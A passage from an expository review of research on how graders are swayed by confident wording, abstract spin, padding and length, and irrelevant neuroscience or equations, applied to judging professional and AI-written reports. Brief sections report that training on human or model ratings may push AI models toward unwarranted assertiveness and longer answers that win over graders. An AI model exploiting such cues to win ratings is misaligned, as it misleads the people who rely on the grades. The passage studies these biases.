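| Faces, in conversation | 56 | 61% | 32% |
| Shapes, in conversation | 82 | 86% | 8% |
| Shapes, in conversation or typed chat | 78 | 85% | 10% |

The pairs who typed did as well as those who talked face to face, so the heuristic doesn't seem to depend on tone of voice or facial expression. Proposing an answer first helped most. Students with good information proposed first on 73% of trials, but students with poor information also tended to get their way when they proposed first. In the third experiment, people with more dominant personalities were more persuasive when they had weak evidence, which is how one would expect the heuristic to fail.

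These experiments varied confidence only by varying the students' information, so they can't show how much confidence would persuade by itself. Some of the better-informed students also described what they saw, which gave their partners a reason to agree as well as a signal of confidence. Payment for agreeing also made it easier for an unsure partner to give way. Pulford and colleagues concluded that people rely on confidence more when reasons are hard to put into words, as with the sizes of shapes, and less when there is plenty to discuss. Most reports are full of reasons, so confidence should have less influence on their readers.

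### Overconfident advisers and mistaken witnesses

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) presented college students with two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that several stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. The other gave more extreme estimates and was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and two of the experiments showed that the adviser's confidence made them think the adviser knew more. The choice was hypothetical, so students could not lose money by following the wrong adviser.

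In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found that errors can also turn students against a confident source. The British Psychological Society describes the case as a car accident with two witnesses, one confident and one not. Students at first found the confident witness more credible, but after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it showed that the confident witness could be sure and wrong, which made the rest of that witness's testimony less reliable.

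The two results are consistent if people rely on confidence until they can easily check whether it is justified. A single exposed mistake is easy to notice, but the students in Price and Stone's experiments could judge the advisers' calibration only by comparing a series of forecasts with what happened to the stocks. Pulford and colleagues cite further work in which feedback that exposed advisers' overconfidence made them less persuasive.

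*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that, among lay judges, reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, in areas such as financial advice and sport. Advisers who made several predictions could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence, as long as they varied it from one prediction to the next. An earlier study by Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) reported that experts recommending restaurants were more persuasive when they sounded uncertain, but in a replication with 1,018 people, an expert who sounded certain was more persuasive, by 0.28 SD.

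The effect of confident wording on someone grading a report should depend on whether they find the report's mistakes. Suppose one analyst writes that the lease "covers all maintenance for ten years" and another that it "appears to cover maintenance throughout", but the contract covers only five years. A manager who doesn't open the contract will probably give the first analyst more credit. A manager who does will find both errors, but the first looks worse and should raise more doubt about that analyst's other figures. Confident wording is safest for the writer on claims that no file can settle, such as "leasing is clearly the lower-risk choice", because the manager can't check them.

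### Cancer specialists and spin

Medical researchers call reporting "spin" when it makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show. Earlier research cited in *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians* (Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues, 2017) found spin in 58% of randomised trials with non-significant results. Many doctors read only a paper's abstract, the short summary at the top, so spin there could affect how they see a treatment.

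Isabelle Boutron and colleagues reported the best-known test of this in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). They took the abstracts of published cancer trials in which the main result was not statistically significant but the abstract's conclusion contained spin, and wrote a second version of each without the spin. The 300 participants were clinicians who had published or run randomised trials or reviewed grant applications in France. Each read one abstract, and a randomly assigned half read a version with spin. The participants did not know what the experiment was testing.

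The main question, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, was whether the treatment would benefit patients. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the group averages.

| Clinicians' rating (0 to 10) | With spin | Without spin | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment would benefit patients | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.03 |
| Rigour of the trial's methods | 4.5 | 5.1 | 0.034 |
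| Interest in reading the full article | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.029 |
| Importance of the study | 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.18 |
| Interest in another trial of the treatment | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.061 |

Shinohara and colleagues estimated the effect on rated benefit at 0.24 SD. By the simplest conversion, a treatment described with spin would get the higher rating about 57% of the time. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35 points. Both average ratings were low, so most of these readers were not convinced the treatment worked.

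Clinicians who read the versions with spin rated the study's rigour lower, whereas a halo effect would have raised those ratings along with the ratings for benefit. (The published interval for this difference, −1.13 to 0.05, doesn't fit the p-value, and the upper limit is probably a misprint for −0.05.) These readers seem to have noticed a weakness in the report but still formed a slightly better opinion of the treatment. They were also more interested in reading the full article, which suggests that some of them wanted to check.

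This evidence is about experts but only partly about wording. According to The ASCO Post, the spin included flattering language, but also leaving out the main outcome, reporting only favourable secondary outcomes and giving incomplete safety data. Leaving out the main result changed an abstract's substance, because it gave clinicians less information to judge the treatment by.

### Doctors who had the numbers

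Shinohara and colleagues designed their trial around this problem. They picked five abstracts of psychiatric trials whose conclusions overstated the results, and made a second version of each with a plainer conclusion, such as that intervention A "was not more effective than control B". They made sure that the methods and results sections of both versions stated the main outcomes and their statistics, and only the conclusions differed. The trial randomised 622 primary care doctors in Japan, none of whom worked in research laboratories or teaching institutions, to read one version or the other.

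Overstated conclusions raised the doctors' ratings of the treatment by only 0.07 points out of 10. The doctors also rated these conclusions almost a point less valid than the plain ones. They seem to have compared the conclusions with the figures above them and trusted the figures.

Some of the overstatements were mild, which may have hidden an effect. One of the five original conclusions cited "strong evidence" that the treatment did *not* relieve hot flushes before mentioning possible benefits for sleep and mood. Doctors are very unlikely to have concluded from this that the treatment achieved its main purpose.

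Two more trials followed Boutron's approach more closely, comparing abstracts with and without spin. Khanpara and Prakash (2021), in *Effect of spin in the abstract of a randomised controlled trial*, tested 128 physiotherapists in Indian hospitals and clinics on one heavily spun abstract. *The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts* (2026) reports an experiment in which 190 clinicians and clinical researchers read abstracts of trials of behavioural treatments for depression.

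| Trial | Professional readers | Abstracts | Rise in rated benefit with spin, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boutron and colleagues | 300 clinicians with research experience | Cancer trials | 0.71 (0.07 to 1.35) |
| Shinohara and colleagues | 622 primary care doctors | 5, psychiatry | 0.07 (−0.28 to 0.42) |
| Khanpara and Prakash | 128 physiotherapists | 1, physiotherapy | 1.8 (0.8 to 2.8) |
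| *The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts* | 190 clinicians and clinical researchers | 10, depression | 0.53 (−0.01 to 1.07) |

The 2026 experiment was largely inconclusive. Its estimate is close to Boutron's, but the interval just includes zero. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 1.8, too low to favour either an effect or no effect.

The result for physiotherapists is large, at about 0.7 SD, but it comes from a single abstract chosen for its high level of spin. In a blog post about the trial, *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?*, Khanpara and Prakash say that most readers of the original version couldn't spot the spin. They suggest optimism about new therapies, weak numeracy and poor critical reading skills as explanations. If they are right, a professional qualification in the field is not enough to protect readers who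 can't interpret the statistics.

The trials don't establish whether confident wording sways professionals only when the numbers are missing. Shinohara's trial, the largest and the only one to isolate the conclusion, fits that idea. But its readers, subject and country also differed from Boutron's, and the difference between the two results could be due to chance (p is about 0.09, calculated from the published intervals). A direct test would give the same group of readers abstracts with and without the key figures, each in confident and plain wording.

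Adding caveats to a text may have little effect on experts either. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, 300 researchers who had published trials each read one summary of a review of medical evidence with favourable results. Half the summaries included a standard section on the review's limitations. Average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10 with that section and 4.6 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Perhaps these readers already assumed that any review has limitations, or skim such sections because they are so common.

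### Patients and caregivers

Spin affected lay readers more than clinicians. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin"*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) showed patients and caregivers news stories about drug research, with or without spin, and asked how beneficial the treatment was likely to be. Spin raised their ratings by 1.7 points for laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 for early trials without randomisation and 2.3 for later randomised trials. Given the reported spread of the ratings, these effects are roughly 0.7 to 0.9 SD, about three or four times the effect among the clinicians in 2014.

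The texts were different, so the comparison doesn't measure how much expertise helps. A news story can leave out far more than a journal abstract, and the lay readers rated how well a drug worked without the training to question the claim. The physiotherapists' result was also close to the patients', which suggests that the amount of spin and the reader's grasp of statistics matter as much as whether the reader is a professional.

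### Certain and hedged wording in AI answers

Before 2025, the main finding on AI text was that people mistake assertiveness for accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) asked paid online workers to judge AI answers that varied in assertiveness, and the workers perceived fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. The researchers also found early signs that training models on human ratings makes their writing more assertive. If so, AI companies had been rewarding models for unwarranted confidence. Those models are now old, but the incentive remains wherever people choose between answers they can't check.

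*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes an experiment in which either a person or a language model gave quiz-takers advice meant to persuade them. The human persuaders used hedging words about 40% more often than the models. The researchers suggest that the models' confident, emphatic style helps to explain why they were more persuasive, but that it could backfire when quiz-takers know that the answer is wrong. Judgments of Tenney's witnesses reversed under the same condition. Because the styles came from different kinds of persuader, other differences in the text may also have contributed to the result.

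Assigning the tone at random solves this problem. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes an experiment in which each AI explanation, with or without an error, appears in a hedged, neutral or confident version. Only the words that signal certainty change, for example from "might" and "perhaps" to "definitely" and "clear", and the researchers check that the edits don't change the length. They justify the design by citing earlier work in which hedging lowered trust and a confident tone raised it even for wrong answers.

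Hedging is useful when it matches the model's accuracy. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites two experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved people's trust, satisfaction and accuracy. In these experiments, the confidence heuristic worked as Thomas and McFadyen described.

A general warning, by contrast, casts doubt on all the answers equally, so it can't help anyone decide which ones to check. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who saw a message about the risks of using a language model for health information trusted such models less on every part of a trust questionnaire, but they were about as confident as everyone else in their decisions about whether to rely on an answer. Citations are more specific, and access to sources may help people identify wrong answers. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that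 citations can also raise trust when the sources barely support the claim. The historians who trusted the bullying article for its references made a similar mistake.

All this evidence on AI text comes from general users, most of them answering short questions, so it can't show how a lawyer or accountant would respond to a hedged memo in their own field. Professionals may also have better reasons to care about hedges. If nobody knows what maintenance will cost after year five, "leasing will probably be cheaper" is more accurate than "leasing will be cheaper", and a grader who prefers the second for its clarity is rewarding a substantive error. Hedging can also be a mistake. If a report hedges a total that anyone could add up from the price list, the writer hasn't done a simple calculation, and marking the report down for sounding unsure would be fair.

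## Length and scores

A manager can see how long a report is before reading it. If one analyst hands in 6 pages on the scanners and another hands in 18, the longer report may seem more thorough, and it may well be. Most research on length concerns school and university essays, because examiners mark thousands of them and their length is easy to measure.

### Word counts and essay marks

In 2005 the SAT, an admissions test for American colleges, added a 25-minute essay. Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, examined 2,820 essays from its first three sittings. Two trained raters marked each essay, and their combined marks ran from 2 to 12. Word count correlated with the mark at 0.62. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in marks that length accounted for, about 39%. The essays averaged 290 words, and each extra 100 words was associated with about 1.3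 more marks.

Other tests show much the same pattern. Chodorow and Burstein (2004), in *Beyond Essay Length*, studied essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) report in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* that word count accounted for 53% of the variation in the human marks, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.73. That calculation allowed the benefit of extra words to level off in long essays. Fleckenstein and colleagues also cite a review by Powers (2005), *Wordiness*, in which most studies found correlations between 0.50 and 0.70.

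Raters may respond to how long an essay looks as well as to how many words it has. Large handwriting or wide spacing can push an essay onto a second page without adding words. SAT candidates who reached the second page of the answer sheet averaged 7.4 marks, compared with 5.3 for those who didn't. Kobrin and colleagues found that adjusting for word count reduced this gap to about 0.7 marks. The adjustment may have been incomplete, because it assumed that every extra word goes with the same gain in marks, and the 16% of candidates who stayed on one page were mostly those who wrote very little.

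Length is more closely related to some marks than to others. In one study of primary school writing that Fleckenstein and colleagues cite, text length correlated at 0.62 with ratings of both overall quality and content, but at only 0.09 with ratings of grammar and spelling. This would make sense if longer texts contain more ideas, or if raters assume that they do. Raters have less need for assumptions about grammar and spelling, because they can see the mistakes.

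### Why the correlation varies

Essay length predicts scores less well when writers have more time. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* compared results from College Board research on the SAT, a separate study and tests he gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

| Writing task | Variation in marks that goes with length | Equivalent correlation |
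|---|---|---|
| 25-minute essay | 40–60% | 0.63–0.77 |
| One-hour essay | about 20% | about 0.45 |
| Essay with 72 hours allowed | 10% or less | 0.32 or less |
| Untimed psychology essay, limit of 1,250 words | 1.7% | 0.13 |

Perelman's explanation is that people writing a 25-minute essay may never have considered the subject before. Some run out of things to say, and the ones who keep going get better marks. People who know the subject, or have days to think about it, can all fill the space, so their essays differ in quality for other reasons. Most academic and professional assignments also specify a length range, and he observes that longer papers within it are usually no better than shorter ones.

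These figures come from different students, tasks and markers, so time may not be the only cause. A word limit by itself reduces the correlation, because it makes the essays similar in length. If the SAT essays had varied half as much in length, and each extra word had been associated with the same gain in marks, the correlation would have fallen from 0.62 to about 0.37. Length would then have accounted for 14% of the variation in marks instead of 39%, even though the raters were marking in the same way.

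The range of ability matters for a similar reason. A test taken by everyone from weak to excellent writers will include some very short, poor essays and some long, good ones, which strengthens the correlation. Students at MIT probably differ less from each other than SAT candidates do. The way essays are selected can also strengthen the correlation. Perelman once claimed that someone who graded SAT essays by length alone would be "right over 90 percent of the time", but Kobrin and colleagues point out that he relied on a small number of marked essays used for training raters. Test-makers probably choose such essays as clear examples of each mark, which would make length seem to predict marks better than it does. In the full sample, a prediction from word count alone would be within one mark of the actual result only a little over half the time.

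The correlation between length and score also depends somewhat on the question students have to answer, ranging from 0.57 to 0.68 across the six SAT questions. It probably varies more between types of writing, since a good argumentative essay needs room to develop its points while a good email usually doesn't.

A professional report is more like the 72-hour essay than the 25-minute one. GDPval's professionals spent hours on work they knew well, so few of them would have written a short memo because they ran out of things to say. But the low correlations for longer assignments don't show that graders would ignore padding, because they come from papers of fairly similar length. A difference in length is much easier to see when one report is three times as long as the other.

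### Holding content fixed

Able writers tend to write more, and a longer essay has room for more evidence, so a correlation between length and marks doesn't show that raters reward length itself. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023), in *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores*, note that researchers treat length as a sign of both fluency in a second language and how much content an essay holds. If length indicates either, it is a valid cue, and raters who gave higher marks to longer essays could be judging them correctly.

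Statisticians use a partial correlation to estimate what remains once some third quality is held fixed. Suppose, as an invented example, that the essay marks correlate at 0.6 with length and at 0.7 with an independent rating of the essays' content, and that length correlates at 0.5 with content. If content were the only reason why long essays get good marks, the correlation between length and marks would be 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The actual correlation is 0.6, so 0.25 is left over. Holding content fixed also removes some of the variation in length and in marks, and the formula rescales the remainder to allow for this:

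(0.6 − 0.5 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.5²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.25 / 0.62 ≈ 0.40

Among essays with equally good content, then, length and marks would still correlate at about 0.40, so length would account for 16% of the variation in marks, compared with 36% among essays in general.

Part of the remaining 0.40 may come from a poor measure of content rather than from bias. If 30% of the variation in the content ratings were random error, the true link through content would be 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5, and the partial correlation would fall to about 0.23. With about 42% error, the partial correlation would fall to zero. But if the people who rated the content were themselves impressed by long essays, holding their ratings fixed would hide some of the bias.

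The remainder can also reflect other merits. A longer essay may explain the same points more clearly, and a rater who rewards that clarity is not making a mistake.

### Trained raters and trainee teachers

Fleckenstein and colleagues tried to separate length from English ability in 2,389 essays by upper secondary students in Germany and Switzerland. The students had 30 minutes to discuss whether a teacher's ability to relate to students matters more than knowledge of the subject. Two highly experienced raters from the Educational Testing Service, which administers TOEFL, scored each essay from 0 to 5. The researchers also had other measures of each student's English, including school grades, reading and listening tests, and the students' opinions of their own writing.

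Students with better English tended to write longer essays, but the correlation was only 0.36. English proficiency and background characteristics such as gender accounted for 38% of the variation in essay scores. Adding length raised this to 62%. Among students with equally good English, essays that were 82 words (1 SD) longer scored about 0.3 points higher on average.

These raters were trained and experienced, so their results suggest that training does not remove the preference for length. Two earlier comparisons that Fleckenstein and colleagues cite also found that length correlated slightly more strongly with the scores of experienced raters than with those of novices. One proposed remedy is to train raters on examples that vary in length at each score, so that they see short essays that deserve high marks.

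The study still can't show that the raters were biased. None of the measures of English covered how well a student could write an argument, so better arguers may have written more and deserved their marks. Students also had instructions to list arguments and counter-arguments and to use as much of the 30 minutes as possible. A student who wrote half a page might have done less of what the task required.

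In a second study, Fleckenstein and colleagues chose 45 essays from the same collection to which both professional raters had given the same score (2, 3 or 4), with equal numbers of short, medium and long essays at each score. Each of 84 trainee teachers marked nine of these essays on the professionals' scale. If the trainees had weighed length as the professionals did, the scores in each row of the table would be about equal.

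| Professional score | Trainees' average, short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |

The trainees gave lower scores to longer essays overall, and the difference was mostly among the weak essays. They may have been penalising length. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that language teachers often think of writing in a foreign language as avoiding mistakes, and a longer text usually contains more of them.

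The professionals' scores could also be the source of the gap. If professionals give a bonus for length, a long essay they scored at 2 was worse in other respects than a short essay with the same score, so trainees who ignored length would mark the long one lower. Fleckenstein and colleagues consider it implausible that beginners are less biased than experts, and they think the professionals' preference for length is at least partly sensible. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it uses the professionals' scores as the measure of quality.

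The selection of essays was also unusual, because the trainees saw as many long, weak essays and short, strong ones as any other kind, though both were rare in the pool. Of the 437 long essays in the pool, 218 had a professional score of 4 and only 15 had a 2. Of the 429 short essays, 22 had a 4 and 147 had a 2. In ordinary marking, length and quality go together so often that relying on length would seldom lead raters far wrong.

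### Padded peer reviews

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested whether experts reward length itself, using referees' reports on papers submitted in 2022 to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose one review of each of ten papers and wrote a longer version, taking care not to add useful content. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

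Much of the added text was filler. One reviewer introduced a criticism with "Training efficiency," which the long version expanded to "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency." Goldberg and colleagues also copied text from the abstract into the review, repeated the summary in other sections, and wrote out the reviewer's tick-box ratings as sentences.

The 458 people who judged these reviews were experts who had all served at the conference, 334 as reviewers and 124 as meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of many papers. Goldberg and colleagues matched them to papers close to their own research and gave them the paper along with the review. None of them had handled that paper for the conference, so they had not seen the original review. The researchers randomly gave each person either the short or the long version of a single review, and did not mention that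 the experiment was about length.

The padded reviews averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale, where 4 means "good", compared with 3.73 for the originals. The judges also rated their agreement with four statements about the review on a five-point scale.

| What the judges rated | Rise with padding | Chance that a rating of the long version is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (7-point scale) | 0.56 | 64% |
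| Coverage: comments on all the required aspects | 0.83 | 71% |
| Constructiveness: gives useful feedback | 0.37 | 60% |
| Substantiation: supports its judgments well | 0.31 | 59% |
| Understanding: shows an adequate grasp of the paper | 0.25 | 57% |

The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen rating of the long version is higher than one of the short version for the same paper, counting a tie as half. With no effect it would be 50%. By the simplest conversion, 64% corresponds to an effect of about 0.5 SD. The effect for the edited economics papers was 0.20 SD, but nearly tripling a review's length is a bigger change than editing a paper's prose.

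Coverage probably rose most because padding is more easily mistaken for coverage than for the other qualities scored. The questionnaire said that a review should comment on the paper's soundness, presentation, contribution, strengths and weaknesses. When a reviewer has ticked "good" for soundness, a sentence repeating that rating looks like a comment, so a judge checking whether the review mentions each aspect would find more to count in the longer version. Some of the increase may therefore come from judges reading the question literally, though the paper's author would learn nothing more from the longer review.

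Some of the rise in constructiveness may be fair too. The questionnaire mentioned a polite manner, and phrases such as "in my opinion" can soften a criticism. The rise in substantiation is harder to justify, because the questionnaire described well-supported judgments as correct and tied to specific content in the paper, such as its results, and the padding gave no new reasons for any criticism. The judges may have let a good impression of the coverage influence this score, a halo effect, or they may have mistaken text copied from the abstract for evidence.

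Having the paper in front of them did not protect the judges from the padding. A judge can use the paper to check whether a criticism is correct, but not whether the reviewer already made it two paragraphs earlier. To notice padding, a judge has to keep track of what each sentence adds, which takes attention more than knowledge of the subject. Similarly, the manager with the scanner price list can use it to catch a wrong total in an 18-page report, but not to find that 12 of the pages repeat the other 6.

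Senior reviewers may have been slightly less swayed by padding. It raised the meta-reviewers' ratings by 0.39 points, compared with 0.58 for the ordinary reviewers. But there were only 124 meta-reviewers, and the plausible ranges for the two groups overlap widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Goldberg and colleagues mention several limits. The judges were volunteers who knew they were in an experiment, and they might have read more carefully if their scores had affected a prize or a reviewer's reputation. People who had reviewed the paper themselves might have reacted differently. The ten long versions all came from one research team, and other kinds of padding might be easier or harder to notice.

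No judge saw both versions, which is the most important limit on applying this result to pairwise grading. Someone who read the two reviews side by side would quickly see that the longer one contains the same three criticisms, and might well prefer the shorter one because it saves time. A GDPval grader does compare documents, but two professionals' reports on the same question usually differ in structure and wording, so the grader would have to work out whether the longer one contains more. This is easier than spotting padding in a document read alone, but harder than comparing two versions of one text. It is unknown how much comparison would reduce the effect.

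In ordinary reviewing, a review's length is some evidence of its quality. Goldberg and colleagues cite research in which longer reviews of accepted articles were associated with more citations for those articles later, perhaps because careful reviewers write more. Padding makes a review longer without making it more careful, and software makes padding almost effortless. Goldberg and colleagues also discuss a study in which scientists compared human reviews of their papers with reviews by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and rated the model's as more helpful than some of the human ones. They warn that a preference for length could produce such a result if the model writes longer reviews.

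### Longer answers from AI systems

Lay readers also trust AI answers more when the explanations are longer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 Americans online and showed them questions with a language model's answer and explanation. The questions ranged from trivia to professional examinations. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was correct and tended to overestimate it. In one of the two experiments, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations increased participants' confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

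Most participants could not judge the answers for themselves. The experiments used models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and a small version of GPT-4o, and these models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly. With a more accurate model, high confidence in its answers would be less of a mistake, but length would still be a poor way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Extra length can also add useful information, which should persuade people. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues tested this in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 304 American adults. Participants rated their opinion of a claim from 0% to 100% before and after reading an AI response. The detailed responses contained more facts, statistics and named sources than the brief ones. People changed their beliefs most after reading detailed responses with a moderately confident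 tone. Very confident responses also changed how strongly people held their views, but less often made them change sides. It is reasonable to find a statistic more convincing than a bare claim, provided that the statistic is real.

*Trust Me on This* (2026) describes an experiment closer to pairwise grading. Participants saw two AI responses to the same question, one objectively better than the other, and chose the one they trusted more. Many picked the worse response when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Named sources increased trust most, though only on factual and technical questions. The experiment did not vary length by itself, so a preference for detail could have come from the number of words, the apparent precision or both.

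In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the length of an AI assistant's answers did not predict how much they persuaded people. But the researchers were testing personalised and warm answers, and personalising an answer added only 21 words on average, so the result is weak evidence about padding. They also warn that their analysis can't separate length from the features they deliberately changed.

Companies train automatic essay-marking systems on human marks, so the software can also pick up the preference for length. According to Barkaoui and Woodworth, length accounted for about 60% of the variation in marks from one such system, e-rater, and 85% in marks from another. Chodorow and Burstein found that early versions of e-rater predicted human marks little better than length alone did, but that a later version relied less on length. *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay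 Scoring* (Jeon and Strube, 2021) suggests that newer systems based on neural networks may have the same weakness.

Language models that judge other models' answers have favoured longer ones too, according to research that Goldberg and colleagues cite. A company that trains a model on those judgments may therefore teach it to write longer answers. A grader who receives a long AI-written report can't assume that someone thought the extra pages were necessary.

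### Whether experts penalise padding

There are good reasons to expect experts to dislike unnecessary length. Perelman points out that a business memo is normally one or two pages long and most kinds of modern writing favour brevity. Professionals also have to use what they read, which should make them impatient with repetition.

*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports that each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn, and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Concrete explanations were associated with better understanding even after the researchers controlled for length, so the problem was probably not the amount of useful explanation. The researchers didn't deliberately vary the length, and the tutor may have written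 more when students were already confused, so the result doesn't prove that shorter replies would have helped.

Evidence that experts mark padding down is harder to find. The padded NeurIPS reviews scored higher on every criterion. The trainee teachers did give long, weak essays lower marks, but they had no experience of marking essays like these.

Neither experiment gave the judges a clear reason to object to length. The reviewers' questionnaire set no word limit and asked about coverage but not concision. Professional requests often do set a limit. If the hospital group asks for a two-page board paper, an 18-page report fails to meet the request, and the grader can say so without deciding whether the extra pages are padding. If the group asks only for advice on whether to lease or buy, the longer report is likely to gain something for appearing complete, at least until the grader notices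 the repetition.

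## What expert knowledge protects a judge against

The machine-learning researchers who overrated padded peer reviews knew the subject and had the paper in front of them. The health and finance experts who judged websites seemed much less impressed by the sites' design. Expertise alone doesn't explain the difference, so it helps to look at experiments that gave lay people and experts the same test. The most useful ones concern a single irrelevant sentence about the brain.

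### A sentence about the brain

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and her team gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation, and asked how satisfying the explanation was. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones just restated it. Each kind came with or without neuroscience that had no bearing on the logic.

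One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge the knowledge of others, which only restates the finding. The extra neuroscience was a claim that circuits in the frontal lobe cause the curse, but knowing which part of the brain is active doesn't explain why people make the mistake.

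Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Adding neuroscience to the bad explanations raised the novices' and students' ratings of them, but not the experts'. The experts found the good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added.

The expert group was small, and each expert saw explanations either with neuroscience or without it, but not both. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test online in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. Their 430 participants ranged from people who hadn't finished school to professors of neuroscience and related fields. Each rated up to four explanations, one of each type, on a scale from −3 to 3.

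Väth and colleagues preregistered the study and fitted a model to the ratings. The table gives the model's estimates as odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the neuroscience doubled the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale, and a ratio below 1 means it lowered them.

| Participants' expertise | Number | Effect of the added neuroscience on the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | × 2.7 |
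| High school diploma | 124 | × 2.0 |
| University degree | 112 | × 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | × 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | × 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | × 0.6 |

Replacing a bad explanation with a good one also doubled the odds, averaged over everyone. So for people with only a high school diploma, an irrelevant sentence raised the odds about as much as a good explanation did. The model assumes that the effect changes by the same proportion at each step, so the figure in each row is approximate, but the trend across rows is clear (p < 0.001).

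Experts resisted the decoration, but Väth and colleagues found no clear evidence that they were better than other people at telling good explanations from bad. Some academics with years of experience gave 2 or 3 points to explanations that explained nothing. Väth and colleagues suggest that experts overestimate how well they understand their own field. An expert may also know the real explanation and fill it in without noticing that the text leaves it out. That would be a serious weakness in a grader, who could easily miss gaps in a report.

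Experts did better in another experiment. Väth and colleagues report that the experts rated good explanations at 1.53 on average and bad ones at −0.66, compared with 0.89 and 0.20 for all participants in the 2024 study. So the failure to spot empty explanations may not be general.

### How large the effect is among lay people

Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments on lay people, in which adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation raised its rating by an average of 0.25 SD. By the simplest conversion, the explanation with the neuroscience would get the higher rating about 57% of the time. Results varied a lot between experiments, and the true effect may be smaller, because small studies with null results seem to be missing from the literature.

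The size of the effect depended on what people were asked. Adding neuroscience to an explanation raised ratings of quality, satisfaction or understanding by 0.28 SD, but raised agreement with the conclusion by only 0.09 SD. A question such as "which report is better?" is closer to a rating of quality, so a verdict on overall quality may be easier to sway than a verdict on whether the figures are correct.

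Pictures of brains persuade readers much less than words about brains do. A 2008 experiment suggested that people agree more with a news article when a brain scan appears beside it. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) repeated the experiment ten times with 1,971 people. Participants read an article claiming that brain scans can detect criminals, with or without the picture, and rated their agreement from 1 to 4. In the new and original data combined, the picture raised agreement by 0.07 points (confidence interval 0 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original experiment alone.

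Michael and colleagues wondered whether the public had become warier of neuroscience, so they also repeated Weisberg's experiment with bad explanations. Neuroscience wording still raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, about 0.4 SD. One reason for the contrast may be that the news article was already full of neuroscience without a picture. They also point out that a scan of the frontal lobes means little to someone who doesn't know where the frontal lobes are.

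The evidence is weaker for irrelevant detail from other sciences. *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* reported that people prefer explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes, as when a biological explanation includes chemistry. But Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, could not reproduce this wider effect in three preregistered experiments, some with identical materials. They suggest that it may be weaker than researchers thought, or changing over time. The replication database FORRT, in its entry for *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, lists another failed replication, but that attempt also didn't clearly detect the difference between good and bad explanations, so it may not have been sensitive enough.

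### Meaningless mathematics

Knowing a document's subject may not protect a judge who is impressed by material from another field. Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too impressed by equations. In *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees each judged two published abstracts, one from anthropology and one from sociology. He added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times to one of them, chosen at random. The sentence made no sense in either abstract.

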